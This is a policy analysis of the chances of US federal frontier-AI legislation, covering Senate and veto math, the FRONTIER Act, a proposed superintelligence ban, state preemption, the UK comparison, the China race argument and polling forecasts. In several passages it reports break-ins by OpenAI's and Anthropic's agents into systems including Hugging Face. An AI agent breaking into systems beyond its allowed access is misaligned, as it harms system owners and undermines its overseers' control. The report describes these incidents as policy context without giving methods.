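The critics' strongest argument is about the evaluators. Sacks disputes the independence of METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The American Conservative reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but that it gets some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties don't show that METR's findings were wrong, but they make the findings easy to dismiss. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a clearer conflict of interest. Fiefia told the December panel that Utah lawmakers were trying to solve that problem. Congress could have an agency assign the auditors and charge developers a fee, which would keep the audits without letting companies choose who conducts them.

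## Passing a federal law: votes, vetoes and state powers

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They will be able to bring up AI bills in either chamber, but they will need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto by President Trump.

### Pivotal votes

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains why Congress often does nothing even when a majority wants change. If senators are ranked from the one who most wants strict rules to the one who least wants them, a bill needs the support of the 60th to end a filibuster. The president must also accept the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber must override his veto, which takes the support of the 67th senator and the 290th representative, ranked the same way.

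These people compare a bill with what they would have without it. On an invented scale, 0 means AI developers have no duties and 10 means every model needs a government license. Suppose existing state laws put the country at about 2, and everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal.

1. The 60th senator's ideal is 4, so she accepts anything between 2 and 6.
2. The president's ideal is 1, so he signs only bills between 0 and 2.
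3. The 67th senator and the 290th representative both have an ideal of 3, so they accept anything between 2 and 4.

A bill at strictness 5 would beat a filibuster, but the president would veto it and Congress would fail to override him. The strictest bill that could survive his veto is at 4. If a disaster moved the president's preferred strictness to 4, he would sign a bill as strict as 6, even if nobody in Congress had changed their mind.

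| Step | Senate votes needed | Beyond the 56 Democrats | House votes needed | Beyond the 259 Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 60, to end a filibuster | 4 | 218 | 0 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 11 | 290 | 31 |

The override figures assume that every member votes, since the Constitution requires two-thirds of those voting, and that all Democrats vote to override. Breaking a filibuster would take about 9% of Republican senators, while an override would take 25% of them and about 18% of House Republicans. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but the president could still veto the bill.

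### Who could supply the votes

Josh Hawley is the clearest candidate in the Senate. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing program before deploying them. The bill went to the Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no floor debate on it. A Democrat will chair that committee from January.

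The other three are harder to name. Four Republican senators objected to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws from the start, but that committed them to protecting state powers, not to supporting federal duties. By March 2026, one of them, Marsha Blackburn, was leading a bill that would override state AI laws in return for protections for children and creators (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

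House Republicans Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and fellow Republican Nathaniel Moran co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. In September, ten representatives from both parties urged House leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But even if all eight Republicans in the new AI safety caucus return in January and vote to override a veto, Democrats would still need 23 more.

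Congress has overridden only about 7% of the vetoes that presidents have returned to it, and an override would require Republicans to vote publicly against a president of their own party. Still, a president who expects to lose may not fight, and he can let a bill become law without signing it. In November 2025, Trump dropped his opposition to a bill releasing the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein two days before the House passed it by 427 to 1, and he then signed it. But no company was lobbying against that bill, and strict AI rules would get far fewer votes.

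### The president's position

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September, speaking about superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His remarks suggest that he was using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general. A week later he announced the voluntary accord with six companies.

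But he does want Congress to pass a law. In a framework published on March 20, the White House asked for a single national standard that would override state laws it considers unduly burdensome. It also opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, so the White House could object even if the bill overrode state laws.

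The next Congress ends on January 3, 2029, before Trump's term does, so for those two years a law that binds frontier developers needs his consent or a veto override. Some events could change his mind, as the June executive order and the September accord suggest, but both were voluntary for the companies.

### What must-pass bills change

Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961. An AI clause in that act can become law even if it would fail as a separate bill, because a senator who dislikes it would have to oppose military pay and weapons programs as well. In Krehbiel's terms, the senator compares the bill with having no defense act instead of with current AI law.

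In December 2020, Trump vetoed the defense bill, partly because Congress had refused to use it to repeal the legal shield for online platforms. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Many Republicans who probably would not have defied him over technology policy alone did so to pass the defense bill.

AI rules attached to the annual defense bill may not survive, because the leaders of the armed services committees negotiate the final text and tend to drop whatever could delay it. The committees that oversee each subject usually have a say too. Opponents of AI rules can also use the defense bill. An attempt to override state AI laws through the bill for fiscal year 2026 failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This year the dispute is over chip exports. Advocates of testing requirements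 would have the best chance if they presented the requirements as national security measures, which defense negotiators are used to handling.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. They introduced its safety provisions separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Reports of a June introduction probably come from confusing the bill with the draft.

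As introduced, the bill sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of any tiers above it in this table. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
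| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Undergo assessment by a federally licensed organization at least every six months |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stronger than the state laws in several respects. It makes losing control of a model a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted. Each day of a violation is a separate offense with a fine of up to $1 million, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million, while the same failure might cost $3 million in New York or Illinois. The revenue test for a large developer is also lower, at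 $50 million over three years instead of the states' $500 million in one, so the heavier duties could reach a company earlier in its growth. But a developer has to meet both the revenue test and a spending test, so one with almost no revenue would escape those duties however much it spent.

Licensed assessors would also judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, not only whether it follows its own framework. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, since a developer could argue that a very useful model justifies considerable danger. The bill requires a developer to say what it will do about an assessor's recommendations, but doesn't expressly require it to carry them out. The Commerce Department might be able to close that gap through its own rules.

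The Secretary of Commerce could go further. On finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model:

1. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
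3. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a new finding.

Violating an order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day and, if the violation is willful, up to ten years in prison. The provision would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The decision would rest with a secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss, so under Trump the power could easily go unused.

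The text also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package that could reach the floor in December. But Trahan was still rewriting the safety provisions on December 1. If the bill hasn't passed by January 3, it will die with the current Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

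### A ban and a kill switch

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the forthcoming Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) and unveiled it on September 23. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and lifted the pause. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

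Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition could cause trouble because lawyers could already argue that today's best models meet it, depending on which tasks they count. A company that broke the ban could face a "corporate death penalty".

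The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu, is much narrower. Besides letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, it would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies would remain free to train and release what they like. Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress, and such a modest bill may well be easier to pass than one that requires audits.

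### State laws as a bargaining chip

Companies gain less from blocking bills in Congress now that states have passed their own laws. Developers face state duties whether or not Congress acts, and only Congress can clearly remove them. A company might therefore accept federal duties in exchange for preemption of state laws.

The administration has tried to weaken state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the effort from a December 2025 executive order, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, to a Federal Trade Commission proposal in July 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the commission has no power to override state law. Lawsuits can work even before a judge rules. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it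 in May with a weaker one. If more states weaken their laws under this pressure, the industry will need to concede less to get a federal statute.

The June draft openly offered the bargain and would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it, while the labor federation AFL-CIO and Public Citizen objected to its preemption of state laws, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Among Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam backed the draft, but the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

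The bargain also divided people who want strict federal rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but rejected its preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

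The July bill narrowed the preemption to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and left states free to protect children and to regulate how businesses use AI. But it dropped the three-year limit. It would also stop states from making developers below the 10²⁶ threshold disclose their catastrophic risks, even though the bill itself would place no duty on those developers.

For people worried mainly about catastrophe, the July version may still have been a good trade. It offered much larger fines, expert assessments and emergency orders in return for giving up state rules that mostly concern disclosure. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce most of the federal duties, which would help if the Justice Department failed to enforce them. The main argument against the July version is that Congress rarely updates a law quickly, while states can respond every year.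 Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, thought even a temporary freeze was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in Washington on December 1, Keith reports.

Trahan's November summary replaced this clause with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws survive. That meets a central demand of consumer and safety groups, but it removes much of what the industry would get in return for accepting federal rules. It also creates a legal problem, because someone has to decide which law is stricter. A state law might cover smaller companies than the federal law does but impose lower fines.

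Neither version has an easy path to becoming law:

- **Floor preemption:** Democrats could pass the bill in the House without any Republicans. They would need four Republican senators, and then Trump's signature or an override. He has little reason to sign a bill that adds federal duties and keeps the state laws he objects to.
- **Full preemption:** Trump would be more likely to sign. But if all 44 Republican senators backed the bill, it would still need 16 Democrats, and Democratic leaders in both chambers would have to schedule a vote that divides their own party.

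A compromise might preempt state rules only for companies that meet the full federal duties, or only while the Commerce Department enforces those duties. The industry's position leaves some room for that, since Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA told the December 1 panel that preemption for its own sake was "not really an objective". But Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, so even full preemption on three subjects may not win over the whole industry.

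### Competition between committees

A bill on AI also has to get past several committee chairs. Saxena reports that the June draft, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees because it also covered schools, research and job training. Its drafters split it up for that reason. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

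A special committee on AI could bring the work together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer hasn't taken a position.

How much the panel speeds up a law would depend on its powers. In 2002 the House created a select committee that collected other committees' recommendations and produced the bill establishing the Department of Homeland Security, which became law within months. The House's select committee on the climate crisis, set up in 2019, could hold hearings and make recommendations but couldn't send a bill to the floor. Committee chairs will find a panel like the 2019 one much easier to accept, but it would do little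 to speed up a law.

At the December 1 panel, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive. They disagree about what the law should contain, which makes their shared doubt somewhat more credible.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has far fewer veto points. A majority government controls most of the House of Commons timetable and can usually count on its MPs to pass its bills. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but by convention it doesn't block what the governing party promised in its election manifesto. No monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708.

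Labour won 411 of the UK's 650 parliamentary seats in July 2024 after promising binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government's first King's Speech, which set out its plans, repeated the commitment in vaguer terms. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it. The government has still not introduced a frontier AI bill. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the Lords, introduced an AI regulation bill in 2023 and again in 2025, but it lacked government support and did not become law.

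The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed their AI bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. That September, American technology companies pledged £31 billion of investment in Britain. Ministers had also considered a broader bill covering copyright, which would have drawn musicians, publishers and AI companies into the same dispute. No opposing chamber or veto stopped the bill, and voters who wanted AI rules evidently didn't make ministers afraid to delay it.

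This suggests that 60 senators and a sympathetic president would make an American law possible but not certain. Leaders would still have to put it ahead of investment, good relations with companies and other uses of their time. A future Democratic president might weigh these priorities much as British ministers did.

The American system also gives supporters of regulation more places to start. When Congress did nothing, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed laws that gave companies a reason to negotiate in Washington. British campaigners have no equivalent of California, so a government that loses interest can halt all progress. Britain also has less to regulate, which limits the comparison. Its best-known frontier developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and ministers could reasonably expect rules made in Washington or Brussels to change its behavior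 more than British rules would.

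## Rivalry with China and the direction of a crisis response

British ministers delayed their AI bill partly to stay aligned with the United States, where the usual argument for delay is competition with China. President Trump and many Republican leaders say that strict rules on American developers would give China the lead in AI. A crisis could weaken or strengthen that argument, depending largely on whom people blame. The same level of public alarm could therefore lead to a law restraining developers or to a rush to fund and deregulate them.

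### How blame sets the direction

If an American developer's system causes harm, Washington can act against the company through hearings, lawsuits and statutes. Voters don't see a foreign enemy who would benefit from the rules, and legislators who want rules can present them as the normal response to a careless business.

If Chinese hackers used AI to shut down American hospitals, or a Chinese company released a model clearly better than any American one, Congress couldn't regulate the hackers or the company, but it could spend money at home. American developers would become part of the nation's defense, and their executives could argue that every required test delays the response. Officials would also have a reason to classify the details, which would weaken public pressure later because voters can't react to accidents in programs they don't know about.

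A third possibility is that people suspect an American company of helping China. Anger at the company and fear of China then both lead them to support a limit on what the company may sell abroad.

The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, is the classic example of acceleration. It suggested that a rival had overtaken the United States and could soon reach it with missiles. Within eleven months Congress had created NASA and put about $1 billion into education, mainly in science, mathematics and languages. News of a rival's lead can evidently produce spending quickly, even when nobody has been hurt. Sputnik is weaker evidence on whether such news loosens safety rules, since no safety law was holding back American rockets. The fear also turned out to be exaggerated. By 1961 American officials knew that the "missile gap" politicians had warned about favored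 the United States.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and the following August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 to 19. The three governments had been negotiating since 1958, and radioactive fallout had already turned many Americans against the tests, so the crisis helped a proposal that was already prepared, as the Exxon Valdez spill did. The treaty bound governments, which could detect each other's tests in the open air, but it let them keep testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. The Soviet Union also expanded its missile force after Cuba, so the crisis led to an arms buildup as well as limits on testing.

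### Polls that name China

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between safety and speed, most choose safety, but the size of the majority depends on how clearly the question states what they would give up by choosing it.

| Poll | Choice offered | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
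| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Review advanced models before release, or avoid new requirements and help American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports the Gallup result, from a question that didn't mention China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the Fox News result. The faster option in that poll mentioned China and drew about twice as much support as Gallup's. But 11% of Gallup's respondents were unsure, while nearly all Fox News respondents chose one of the two answers, so the wording about China may explain only part of the difference.

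The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the third question. Its introduction mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, but neither answer option mentioned that China might win, while the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The institute favors safety rules, and it recruited its 1,007 likely voters through online opt-in panels. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for oversight in the same survey ranges from 59% to 78% across eight wordings.

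Results are closer when the question states the tradeoff more bluntly. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) asked people to choose between safe, well-regulated AI, "even if that means China develops faster", and developing AI as quickly as possible, with fewer safeguards, to beat China. Among Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement, 54% chose safety. MAGA voters, whom Republican senators worry about in primaries, split 42% to 42%. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority still preferred stricter rules when the question raised the possibility of losing the lead, and more Republicans favored than opposed them.

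American leadership in AI looks like a public demand when surveys don't ask people to give anything up for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports one such survey from 2025, in which 72% of 2,000 Americans rated leadership at least 6 out of 10 in importance. RAND took this as strong agreement with the White House. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used more demanding wording, and 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. People over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to say so. But older people were also the most worried about AI's risks in the AI Policy Institute's survey, so the age group that votes most reliably feels both concerns most strongly.

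Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is already ahead in AI, while 12% think the United States is. Sputnik shocked people who had assumed their country led. News of a Chinese AI breakthrough might surprise the public less than Sputnik did, though it could still alarm Congress.

Voters can also treat rivalry as a reason to restrict companies. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose a priority for AI policy, 71% picked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and 17% picked giving developers freedom to innovate. In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) found that 85% of the Republican voters it surveyed thought advanced AI companies should have to undergo outside audits to show that their systems were secure and posed no major national security risks.

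### Experiments on the race argument

Few experiments test whether talk of a race changes what people want, and the best-known one didn't ask about rules for developers. In that experiment, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the research center GovAI told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then randomly chose some of them to read one of three short messages. In one, a security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could cause a catastrophic war. The third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then said whether they agreed with spending more on military AI, and with working hard to cooperate with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages.

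The call to stay ahead changed little. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military spending by 27%. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). GovAI published the results in 2019, years before ChatGPT, when most respondents had probably given the subject little thought.

A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, comes closer to the question of regulation. Support for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points, to 33%, after the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, but half still wanted limits. The poll wasn't a randomized experiment, so some people may have changed their answers because the pollster seemed to expect it. Respondents also heard no reply to the argument. A better test would randomly assign people to hear the race argument, a safety argument, both or neither,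 and then ask about a specific bill. Until then, about 14 points is a reasonable guess at how far the race argument can shift opinion when unopposed. A shift of that size would not have removed the majority in any of the table's three polls.

### DeepSeek and the American response

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model and, according to DeepSeek, cost much less. DeepSeek's chatbot soon became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

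DeepSeek reinforced a policy that had already changed. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke President Biden's order on AI safety, and he did so on the day R1 was released. Three days later, before the market fell, he ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. DeepSeek had a clearer effect on lobbying. In March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow, and asked for relief from state AI laws. Two months later, Senator Ted Cruz floated a moratorium on those laws at a hearing about winning the AI race. The race argument got preemption onto the agenda, but the moratorium was defeated.

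The release also did not lead to lasting limits on chip sales. In April 2025 the administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions, but it reversed the ban that summer. In December it let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the government would take 25% of the revenue. DeepSeek pushed policy toward acceleration, mostly by giving companies a new argument against regulation, but Congress created no equivalent of NASA.

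### After the 2026 incidents

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents should have favored restraint, since American companies were to blame. Trump still argued that the United States had to keep racing China. In late September he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI on the day he announced the voluntary accord. Leading AI executives were urging caution at the time. A president can therefore use the race argument after an accident at home, even when the companies involved aren't asking him to.

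That month his administration also began working with China on the risks. On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to an alert system at the White House later that week. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But a day before the leaders were due to meet again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the system or what would happen after an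 alert.

The channel is a small step toward restraint. It places no duty on developers, just as the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, weeks before the test-ban treaty, didn't limit any weapon. But American officials can warn Beijing only about incidents they know of, and no federal statute requires developers to report them. Supporters of mandatory reporting could argue that the United States can't keep its side of the agreement without such a requirement.

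Public support for shared international safety standards is moderate. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55% of respondents supported them and 26% opposed them after hearing that adversaries such as China might carry on without restrictions. Republicans supported them by a narrower margin, 49% to 33%.

### The Nvidia scandal

US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of routing Nvidia chips to China.

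The legislative response was fast. On December 3, 35 days after The New York Times broke the story, Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is a generation ahead of the H200, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips. Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues described an earlier version as permanent.
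- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Congress still had to pass the defense bill. Much of the text predated the story, but an analyst cited in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* said the scandal had given it new momentum.

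Public opinion probably changed less than the politics did. In June, 64% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents already supported export controls on AI hardware and software, with 16% opposed. But Nvidia had become less able to resist them. A year earlier it had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a milder measure from the defense bill. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote that measure, told Huang at the December 3 hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. After the scandal, Republican leaders had little to gain from defending Nvidia and a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January.

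In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The 2025 defeat shows that invoking China isn't always enough. In 2026 the sponsors had a prepared text, a bill that Congress passes every year, and a disgraced opponent. The FRONTIER Act, whose text was still changing, had none of these advantages.

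### Whether export limits are frontier regulation

Export limits are binding, and a statute would be harder to trade away than a Commerce Department rule that the president can change. But the duties in the three bills fall on chip sellers, equipment makers and cloud providers, not on model developers as such.

Limits on remote access to computing power would also affect some frontier developers, such as Google, because they rent computing power to others. A rule that took effect on November 19 already requires a license to send advanced chips to data centers in any country that provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule matters in places like Johor, Malaysia, where Chinese companies lease about 65% of data center capacity (The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access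 to American chip technology* (2026)).

This rule also removed the export control that came closest to frontier regulation. In January 2025 the Biden administration had restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. The Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce that control. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll that Time reported, 63% of voters thought exporting powerful models to adversaries should be illegal. During a scandal about China, Washington tightened the limits on chips and dropped the one on models, and hardly any voters would have noticed.

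Rivalry could still lead to duties on frontier developers, most plausibly security requirements. If Chinese spies stole an American model, Congress might require developers to protect their weights from theft, a measure that 70% of the institute's respondents supported. That would be binding regulation of frontier AI, but it would do little to protect the public from harm the models cause.

| Event | Whom people could blame | Main direction | New binding duties on frontier developers |
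|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | A Chinese company | Acceleration | None |
| Agent break-ins, July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Weak restraint, which Trump resisted | None |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Neither country | Weak restraint | None |
| Nvidia scandal, November 2026 | Nvidia, Megaspeed and China | Restraint of chip sales | None, except for developers that rent out computing power |

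Export limits may speed up American AI, because American buyers can get the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. If the limits widen the American lead, they would weaken the claim that the country can't adopt safety rules without falling behind China. Huang argues that the limits will narrow that lead in the long run by giving Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, a protected market in which to improve its chips.

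### China's own rules

China already regulates AI, contrary to the assumption behind the claim that regulating means losing to China. Since August 2023, Chinese companies offering generative AI to the public have had to follow binding national rules. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. DeepSeek's chatbot was subject to these rules when R1 alarmed Washington. *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of seven countries, found support for regulating AI highest in China, Britain and the United States, though people in China may be wary of telling a pollster that they disagree with official policy.

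The Chinese rules disprove the claim that any binding law makes a country lose the race, but they don't settle whether a particular American bill would slow American developers. Much of the Chinese system controls what a chatbot may say, and it exempts research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so it may hardly affect the training of new models. A yearly audit or a duty to report accidents wouldn't delay training much either. A required pause between model generations would, so the fear of losing to China is a stronger objection to a pause, unless Beijing accepts a similar limit.

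## Predictions of a public backlash and how they have fared

Public alarm about AI can push Congress toward restraint or toward a race with China. Since at least December 2024, forecasters have made predictions, with dates and numbers, about how much alarm there would be, what would cause it and whether a law would follow. They mostly got the direction of opinion right, but they overestimated how many people would call AI the country's top problem, and many expected job losses to cause the anger. Those who doubted that Congress would pass a law have been right so far.

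### How many people would put AI first

Each month Gallup asks about 1,000 Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Several forecasts rely on that question.

The boldest numerical predictions come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. In October 2027, a leaked memo reveals that the leading company's newest system is unsafe. In the backlash that follows, 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem, and the White House sets up a joint oversight committee of officials and company representatives. Even in this scenario, the backlash does not lead to a statute.

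Forecasts for 2025 were more modest but still too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted what share of Americans would name computers or technology by the end of that year. The median answer was 2%. The actual share, averaged over several months, was 0.625%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. That rise was only 11–15% of what the forecasters expected, and it may be chance, since it amounts to roughly 25 people instead of 15 across four polls of 1,000 people each.

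The forecasters weren't typical Americans. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. People who worry about AI probably overestimate how many others do. The forecasters didn't overestimate AI in general, though. They expected three leading developers to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion.

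Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, also expected too much public concern in 2025. On Planned Obsolescence, she then predicted that 2% of people would name technology in December 2026, up from 1% a year earlier, and gave a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 1% and 7%. She would have preferred to track AI's median rank among issues, but knew of no regular poll that measured it. Blue Rose's ranking, which put AI 29th of 39 issues, is the closest measure so far.

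Her forecast of AI's popularity looks shakier. David Shor's polling had found optimism about AI roughly four points ahead of pessimism, and she expected that lead to hold through 2026, though she allowed more room for a fall than a rise. *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*, an opinion column in The Blaze, cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. But NBC didn't ask Shor's question, so testing the forecast would require repeating his poll.

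Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were more skeptical about an improvement. In December 2025, they gave a 33% chance that the share of Americans who say AI does more good than harm would rise from 12% to at least 13% in 2026 (*Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*). Gallup (2026) has since reported that Americans cooled toward AI, young adults most of all, which makes a rise on this question unlikely.

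### What would cause the anger

Many forecasters expected anger over jobs. On Manifold's *What will the dominant theme(s) of the first AI protest*, traders gave job displacement a 45% chance of being the main theme of the first AI protest with more than 100,000 people, and human extinction a 5% chance. Data centers weren't among the options, so anyone who expected them had to choose "Other". The protest in *AI 2027* also takes place when AI is taking some jobs.

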